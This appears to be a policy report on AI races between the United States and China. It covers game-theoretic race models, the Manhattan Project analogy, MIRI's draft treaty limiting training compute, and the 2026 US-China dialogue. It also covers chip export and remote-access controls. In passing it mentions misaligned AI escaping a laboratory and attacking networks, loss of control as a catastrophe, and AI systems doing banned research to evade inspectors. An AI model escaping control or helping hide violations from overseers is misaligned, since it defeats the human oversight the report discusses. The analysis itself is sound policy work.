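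Smaller powers can combine their leverage. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for France, Britain, the EU or any other willing countries to start building international cooperation themselves. It argues that delay lets the leading states secure advantages that are hard to reverse. Such a group would have the most influence while both superpowers still wanted its markets, researchers and chip machinery.

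A state can rehearse its response to a crisis for relatively little money. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that each put 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of cabinet members facing an AI-enabled crisis. Countries with no frontier laboratory can also keep manual controls for their power grids, store backups offline and decide in advance whom to call in Washington and Beijing.

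## Does racing to stay ahead make a country safer?

A government that wants to avoid having to steal a rival's superintelligence, or bargain with its owner, could try to build the system first. Racing means speeding up AI development to beat a rival and accepting less testing and fewer safeguards. This could make a country safer if its rival will race regardless and the country in front uses its lead to work on safety. If the rival might otherwise have held back, racing can cause the danger the government fears.

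### The case for a lead

Suppose American officials think that if they build a superintelligent system, there is a 10% chance they will lose control of it. They also think that if they don't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which they consider just as bad. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses these figures to show why a government that puts its survival first would go ahead, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% one. The paper opposes racing, but this is a fair statement of the case for it.

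A lead could also give a country more time, and Aschenbrenner would use some of that time to work on alignment. With the present lead of four to nine months, any pause would have to be short. He also expects a lead to give Washington the bargaining power to set up an international safety regime.

*Against racing to AGI* presents two further arguments for racing, though it rejects the conclusion. The first is that slowing AI down might also slow safety work. Safety researchers need powerful systems to study, because methods that work on weak models may fail on strong ones, and strong models could do some of the research. The second is that if well-behaved AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, people would benefit from having it sooner.

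Supporters of a lead also doubt that China would join a pause. When the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the think tank said pausing alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

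### A race between two states

Norland and Sarvia, two invented countries, must each decide whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 10 and losing is worth −10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins. If neither races, both get 0.

Racing can also cause a disaster, such as an AI that nobody controls. If that happens, each country loses D and the result of the race no longer matters. The risk of disaster is 20% if both countries race, 10% if one does and zero if neither does.

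If Norland races alone, it has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing D, so it can expect 9 − 0.1D. Sarvia can expect −9 − 0.1D. If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, and each can expect −0.2D.

| | Expected result | If D is 50 | If D is 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A state that races alone | 9 − 0.1D | 4 | −3 |
| A state that holds back alone | −9 − 0.1D | −14 | −21 |
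| Both race | −0.2D | −10 | −24 |

If Sarvia holds back, Norland does better by racing if 9 − 0.1D is more than 0, that is, if D is below 90. If Sarvia races, Norland compares −0.2D with −9 − 0.1D, and racing is again better if D is below 90. The same goes for Sarvia. So when D is below 90, each state races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With D at 50, each state ends up with −10 instead of 0.

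Above 90, each state holds back even if its rival is racing, because joining in would double the risk of disaster.

This changes if the winner is more hostile. If the harm from losing were 20 instead of 10, Norland would still match Sarvia's restraint once D passed 90. But if Sarvia raced, Norland would race too until D passed 140. Between 90 and 140, each state wants to do whatever the other does. This is a trust dilemma, in which both states can safely hold back only if each expects the other to.

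### When they disagree about the danger

If the loss is again 10, but Norland thinks D is 120 while Sarvia thinks it is 50, Norland holds back and Sarvia races, so the state that takes disaster less seriously gets the technology. Norland expects −21, which is better than the −24 it would expect from racing, and Sarvia expects 4.

If Sarvia is right about D, Norland is too cautious and gets −14, which is 4 worse than the −10 it could have had by racing. If Norland is right, Sarvia's mistake leaves Sarvia only 3 worse off but Norland 21 worse off. Most of the damage from a reckless state's mistake can therefore fall on its careful rival.

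Norland could try to persuade Sarvia that the danger is real, since Sarvia would stop if its estimate rose above 90. Norland could also pay Sarvia to stop. Sarvia would want a little over 4, and its restraint is worth 21 to Norland, but they would still need a deal both could trust.

Roussel and colleagues find a similar outcome, which they call Subversion, in a model of a leader and a laggard. The leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. They also find that states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, and that a pause is easier to sustain if winning matters less.

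### What if holding back doesn't lower the risk?

In the worked game, Norland can halve the risk of disaster by staying out of a race that Sarvia has already joined. Some formal models leave out this reduction in risk, which makes racing look more attractive.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. The first to build it gets a payoff of A, and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, each bears the full shared cost, c. If one country races and the other is cautious, the cautious one has a chance x, less than half, of building AGI first.

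A country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than the shared loss, c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter, this product is 2. If c is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is higher, they could settle on either mutual caution or racing. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same however large c is, because its own caution would no longer reduce the danger.

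Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, with smaller rewards for progress along the way. If c is 1, rushing brings a net gain of 1 if AGI arrives that round. When AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution can last as long as steady progress yields at least 0.11 more than rushing in the rounds before AGI. With a 50% chance, it would have to yield at least 1 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. It may be hard from the start, because companies with the best models often earn more than cautious ones.

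Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. In Tan's model, two states are already racing and must decide whether to deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and brings the leader V. Otherwise both states suffer D. If the winner takes everything, the results are:

- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

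The disaster term is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. The state therefore deploys once πV exceeds I, however bad the disaster would be.

For example, let π be 0.8, I be 8, D be 100 and V be 20. The leader's expected payoff is −12 and the follower's is −20. A state would then deploy a system that it expects to leave it worse off, because it expects to do even worse if it lets its rival deploy one. Tan calls the range of values for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from V = 10 to V = 35, and doubling D would raise the upper limit to 60. Tan also predicts that a limited AI accident wouldn't stop the race, because coming second would be as bad as before.

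The algebra is sound, but Tan compares deploying a system only with letting a rival deploy an equally dangerous one. If the rival might also wait, the leader's choice could be between −12 and something near 0. If holding back would lower the risk, D no longer cancels out. Tan's result is most relevant to the last days of a race, when each side believes the other is about to deploy, and is a poor reason to start racing years earlier.

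A state has an extra reason to hurry if it thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. If Norland rates its own system 80% safe and Sarvia's 70% safe, and D, the harm from a disaster, is 100, being first is worth an extra 10 to Norland. If Sarvia believes the reverse, then the more the two states fear disaster, the harder they will both race. Tan calls this the saviour's trap and gives Anthropic's Dario Amodei as an example of this reasoning. Much of the argument for an American lead has the same form.

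In the simplest game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding wonder weapons, repeated play or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. The two countries can cooperate against proliferation only when the game includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

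### The number of racers and what they know

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams that could each give up some safety for speed. They found that adding teams can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind can work out how much safety it must give up to stay ahead.

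The number of teams matters because the United States has several competing laboratories. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. American laboratories might therefore cut corners to beat each other even if China were far behind.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about information, because the developers in their model watch whether a rival has stopped. They write about two companies but say the model may also apply to states. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the added risk outweighs the added profit. If each finds out slowly enough, both may continue until disaster.

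If each developer strongly suspects that the other would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, faster monitoring can do harm at first, because each side would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. A race could speed up if stolen test results show a rival close behind, but proof that the rival had halted training could slow it down.

There is also some evidence from people playing such a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end, and falling behind led to unsafe choices. The players weren't governments, but if governments react in the same way, a country that pulls ahead could make its rival more reckless and would share in any disaster that followed.

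### Do the arguments for racing defeat themselves?

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. A rival that expected this would have good reason to spy on the leading project or attack it. Successful spying would shrink the lead, and if spying failed, the rival would be more tempted to attack.

They see three ways a race might avoid provoking an attack. The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then there would be little need to race. The leader might hide its project, but a project that large would be difficult to hide. Or the rival might think it could still win, but that requires a close race, which would leave the leader no spare months for safety work.

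Winning the race could also harm the country that wins. A company, a project leader or a few security officials might control the system, and if it gave them a decisive advantage over foreign armies, it would presumably give them one over their fellow citizens too. Americans who want to beat China to protect democracy could end up with a government they can't vote out.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But the Norland game is also a trust dilemma when losing costs 20 and D is 100, and in that case each state would need to see more than an 80% chance that its rival will hold back. A government therefore can't work out how much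 trust it needs just from knowing that the race is a trust dilemma.

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues warned that a country that races risks losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. They also question Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to work on safety. The plan assumes that China wouldn't attack first, that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses, and that American leaders would care about safety once they were ahead. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has pursued global AI dominance while showing little concern about alignment.

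The most serious doubt seems to be about what leaders would do once ahead, because a lead only gives a government the option of slowing down. No team in the Intelligence Rising games chose to delay its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns.

In response to the claim that safety research needs frontier models, *Against racing to AGI* argues that researchers also need time to study them. If AI develops twice as fast, they have half as long with each generation before the next replaces it. Some protective measures, such as new laws and agreements between governments, can't be sped up much.

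The paper also revises the usual payoffs step by step:

| | Case for racing | After counting the risks | After doubting dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hold back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the last column, racing no longer scores higher than restraint if the rival holds back, but it still scores higher, 1 to 0, if the rival races. The numbers only rank the outcomes. The paper argues that no rival is certain to race and that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. It takes no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

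A government may have to act before it knows its rival's intentions, as people who favour a lead point out, but it can stay ahead without racing. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish between keeping a general technological advantage and racing to superintelligence. The United States could keep its advantage in chips and protect its model weights while testing its systems properly. Parrack's case for pausing from a position of strength depends on this kind of lead. However, Beijing might not be able to tell such a lead apart from a race.

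China may not be racing, given that AGI is not its leaders' stated goal. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They fear that talk of a race could persuade Beijing to start racing.

### The race against a German bomb

The United States has misjudged a rival in such a race before. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Many of the scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project had fled Europe and were terrified that Hitler would get the bomb first.

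In 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war. The Americans began the Manhattan Project that same year, racing a rival that had largely given up on building one. The project would cost about $2 billion and employ more than 100,000 people, while German physicists continued small-scale reactor research and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

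The Americans found strong evidence that Germany was not close to building a bomb only in November 1944, when an Allied intelligence team seized a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, since his reason for joining had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, about ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and used two against Japan in August.

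The Germans had misjudged the race as well. Ten captured German scientists heard about Hiroshima while British intelligence was secretly recording them. Several had assumed that Germany was ahead, and Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news.

The decision to start the Manhattan Project was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists and a head start, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. The project's later years are a better warning for AI. Fear of Germany justified the huge project long after the German effort had stalled, and by the time the Americans learned this, it had other purposes and too much momentum to stop.

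Even then, some of its leaders thought they shouldn't take certain risks to win. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. If the risk were three in a million, which was his limit, a state in the worked game would refuse to race alone only if it put D above three million.

The Manhattan Project couldn't provoke Nazi Germany into a crash programme of its own, because the Germans didn't know about it. But China would probably notice an American crash programme to build superintelligence, and might respond by starting the race that the United States had wrongly assumed was already under way.

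## Could rivals agree to hold back?

The United States and China could avoid such a race by agreeing to limits that each could check. By December 2026 they had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had agreed to limit what it builds. Inspectors could probably verify a ban on very large training runs today, though better training methods would make this harder every year.

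### What an agreement would have to limit

An AI's abilities depend mainly on how much compute its makers use to train it and how good their methods are. A ban on superintelligence has to limit both compute and research, because laboratories could otherwise keep advancing through whichever was left unrestricted, by building larger clusters or improving their methods.

Each state would also need verification, a way to check that the other keeps its promises. Inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but that access may also expose military and commercial secrets. A government might reject a useful agreement because it doesn't want foreigners inside its data centres.

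### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of the agreement's governing council. Other powerful states could join the council later.

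The draft sorts training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use:

- above 10^24 operations, training is banned
- between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval and monitoring
- below 10^22, they are free to train

The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so a laboratory couldn't legally train another model on that scale, but people could keep using existing models.

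**Chips.** Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Governments would search for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, spies, whistleblowers and inspections. They would also track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

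**Research.** The treaty would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, with exceptions for safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work. Inspectors would interview these people and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

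Under the draft treaty, members would respond to a violation first with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could use force as a last resort. Unlike states that threaten sabotage without a treaty, they would have agreed in advance on what was forbidden. But bombing a Chinese or American data centre would be just as dangerous with a treaty as without one. Force is a more believable threat against a small country than against either founder, China or the United States. If one of them broke the treaty, its main punishment would be that the other resumed its own programme.

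The halt would last until researchers had built up a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the world would give up some useful AI, that the United States would lose its lead, and that governments could abuse their new powers to monitor people and computers. They consider these drawbacks less serious than the risk of extinction, which many experts put at around 10%.

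### Where cheating would pay

The more chips a state used to cheat, the faster it could train a system, but the easier it would be to catch. Suppose that training a superintelligent system takes 10^27 operations. Nobody knows the real figure, but this one shows how the limits work. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second in practice. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods divide the compute needed for a given result by three every year, or by 243 over five years.

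| Hidden H100s | Approximate price | Training time with today's methods | After five years of better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 2,000 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 32 years | 48 days |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 4 months | 11 hours |

With today's methods, only the largest of these clusters would be worth hiding, and it would need as much electricity as a large town. Five years later, better methods could let a cheat use 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building. This is why the draft restricts research, and why secret research is probably the most rewarding way to break it. A single discovery could also make years of counting chips useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

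Inspections also have to be better if a cheat needs less time. If inspectors have a 40% chance of finding a hidden project in any year, a three-year project has a 22% chance of going undetected, and a six-month project has a 77% chance.

Counting 99% of the chips might not be enough. A country with the equivalent of three million H100s would still have 30,000 undeclared, enough to finish the imaginary training run in just over a year. Scher and colleagues therefore reject plans that monitor only new chips or rely on owners to declare their old ones voluntarily.

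Interviews with human researchers, one part of the plan, have become less effective since November 2025 because AI systems now lead some research tasks. A state could assign banned research to AI systems to avoid the risk that human researchers might reveal it. Scher and colleagues warned that if AI could automate much of its own development, a treaty would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. That would require much more intrusive inspections.

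### A cartel instead of a treaty

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI. In Perry World House's collection, they place AI in a "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are often functionally identical and are deeply integrated. Nuclear technology has a narrower range of uses, and its infrastructure is visible, so inspectors can monitor an enrichment plant without inspecting other industries. Inspectors looking for military AI might have to examine a data centre that serves banks and hospitals as well as the army.

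MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem by limiting all large training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors then don't have to decide whether a large model is military. But they still have to enter the data centre, so the draft does less to protect the secrets kept there.

Vaynman and Volpe would focus on making military AI recognisable. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set common standards, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols for military systems. The cartel could start with a few members because it doesn't depend on a universal treaty. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved products and help with compliance costs, and because those that stayed out could lose valuable markets.

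Suppose Norland and Sarvia agree to run military AI only on marked chips. Sarvia's inspectors could count the marked chips at a Norlandian base without reading the software, but they would also need some assurance that Norland's army wasn't using unmarked ones. Norland could cheat by keeping its marked systems for display and planning its attacks with a civilian model rented from an ordinary data centre. This would become more useful as civilian models improved.

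The cartel could reduce the risk that a state mistakes a commercial project for a military one. It wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence, because a company could train it as a civilian product and the government could take it over later. MIRI's treaty addresses that danger but would require much more verification. The cartel looks easier to start, since its members could agree on standards for a few weapons before moving on to everything else.

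### What governments have agreed

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk and exchange warnings. Every plan to limit AI development itself was still a proposal.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US-China dialogue on AI | Agreed |
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | Agreed, but neither side has publicly defined an incident |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Agreed, according to the US Treasury secretary |
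| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in Congress, not law |
| MIRI's treaty | Proposed by a nonprofit |

Fudan University traces official US-China dialogue on AI to a presidential meeting in San Francisco in November 2023. When Donald Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety. He said the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Five days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, but Xinhua's short report, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), doesn't mention a protocol.

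Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials at first suspected the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model were American hype. They then began to worry that American companies would keep such models from China while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed to them. Lee thinks this worry gives China a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, escalating cyberattacks and crisis communication, but she also expects Beijing to speed up its work on AI agents.

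In Washington on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Their presidents met again four days later. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

Both governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their statements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to "AI". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. Trump prefers it as a name for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish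 AI communication channel* (2026). So the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue covers AI of every kind and isn't a negotiation about whether to build superintelligence.

*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But the White House didn't define an AI incident, which could mean an escaped model, a large cyberattack, or a worrying test result known only inside the laboratory. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

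Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, their third meeting of the year. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said beforehand he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

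Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The scope is unclear because AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major military actions". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. An officer who approved a list of targets in ten seconds might satisfy it. Even that would be difficult to check, since a rival would have to see inside a command centre during a war.

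**The Manchester Compact.** On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks would go further than anything Trump and Xi have announced. But Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so Britain may struggle to win support from the country with the most advanced laboratories.

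**The American bill.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise today's AI. In November Casar named as a priority for the next Congress a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

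American law couldn't stop a Chinese laboratory from catching up during the pause. The bill could still help negotiations if Washington offered to enforce it in return for a similar Chinese law. But China would need a way to check that secret American military projects also complied with it.

### Would a rival cheat?

The usual objection to any such agreement is that the other side would break it in secret. A state that kept its word could then lose its lead, and perhaps much more if superintelligence turned out to be decisive. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks this would help China catch up. Chinese leaders could also fear that American companies would cheat, since those companies have far more chips that they could hide.

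The Cold War gives this objection some support. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which provided no routine inspections, in 1972 and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Inspections made a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles more successful. American and Soviet inspectors were stationed outside each other's missile factories, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. Good inspections can evidently support an agreement for decades, but inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can keep track of ideas for training an AI.

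Supporters of an agreement reply that rivals share some of the danger. If Sarvia secretly built a system that it couldn't control, that system could harm Sarvia as well as Norland. In the race game, each state held back when the possible disaster was large enough, even if its rival was racing. But leaders would hold back for this reason only if they believed the danger was that large. Chinese or American officials who thought they could control superintelligence would still be tempted to cheat.

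The shared danger is a better argument for limited agreements, because a state gains less by breaking them. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Neither had to trust the other to disarm, and both had a strong interest in preventing an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If a misaligned AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American networks, China could use a similar channel to tell the United States that the attack was not deliberate. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite the rivalry.

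A government could still stay silent to hide its weakness, or refuse to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular exercises would test whether the channel works before anyone needs it.

Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the stricter limits in stages. That is probably the only politically realistic route to their treaty. But delay makes cheating easier. By their own figures, each year of talks without limits on research lets a cheat get the same result with a cluster a third as large.

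Export controls could make the first stage harder. Inspectors would need a full count of China's chips, but some Chinese companies obtained theirs through smuggling, and declaring them would reveal this to the US government, which banned the sales. The United States might have to promise not to punish those companies, or let them keep the chips under inspection, before China would provide an honest list.

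## What do governments keep out of a rival's reach?

The export controls that could complicate an agreement are also the United States' main tool for stopping China from catching up. Governments also try to keep models, methods and researchers away from their rivals. American controls have denied China a great deal of compute, but it is much harder to tell how far they have held back its AI. Some of these measures also hurt the country that imposes them.

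### Chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration blocked sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of many machines for making advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping advanced Chinese chip factories. The limit on chips depended partly on how quickly they exchanged data with each other, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

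In October 2023 Washington banned the H800 too. The new limit was based on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of just under 2,400. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 but allowed it again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

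| American measure | What it covers | How companies get round it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022 and 2023 | Sales of powerful AI chips to China | Smuggling, or chips designed to fall below the limit | In force, with some licensed sales |
| Equipment and memory controls, 2022 to 2024 | Machines for making advanced chips, and the fast memory that AI chips need | Stockpiling, front companies and older machines | In force |
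| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chip sales to most of the world | Never enforced | Rescinded |
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones | Selling a stake or setting up a new company | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies | Small separate sites, or tenants that hide their owners | In force |

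The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes a cap of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, for countries outside a small group of close allies. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips wouldn't have counted towards the cap. The aim, according to CSIS, was to leave fewer spare chips around the world that could end up in China. Chip companies and several friendly governments objected, and the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

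Trump later permitted some sales of the H200, a much better chip than the H20. A January 2026 rule let officials approve H200 exports case by case, up to half the number American customers had bought. CNAS (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them to Americans, which would let China buy 850,000. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* warned that sales on this scale would seriously strengthen Chinese frontier AI, and that nobody could feasibly stop the Chinese army from benefiting.

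In July the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

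Congress may soon make the controls harder to reverse. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bill would ban exports to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for 18 months and require companies to track their chips, as Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. It also includes the MATCH Act, which would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said negotiators had softened the act but that it would still stop sales of several critical tools.

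### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could avoid the chip controls, often legally, by renting chips in other countries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives several examples. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or $80,000 a chip, though the price presumably included electricity and other running costs.

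The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to stop this. Its co-sponsor John Moolenaar argued, in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware, that American chips outside China were fuelling the Communist Party's AI ambitions. Before the bill became law, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November without waiting for public comment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The Treasury secretary also leads the AI talks with Beijing.

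The rule has two main requirements. First, companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in, or with a parent company in, China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Second, they need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt from the second requirement if the exporters file reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

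"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. INF Tech's Indonesian cluster would be about seven times the limit if all its chips were B200s, and Tencent's Japanese cluster would be 45 times the limit. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Officials will consider applications case by case, so they may approve some.

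A Chinese company could still rent 300 B200s at each of ten unconnected sites. The rule counts linked data centres together, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, so the sites would have to work separately. That would be fine for running a chatbot but bad for training a large model. Suppliers must investigate their customers, but the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, so a tenant could also avoid it by hiding its Chinese owner.

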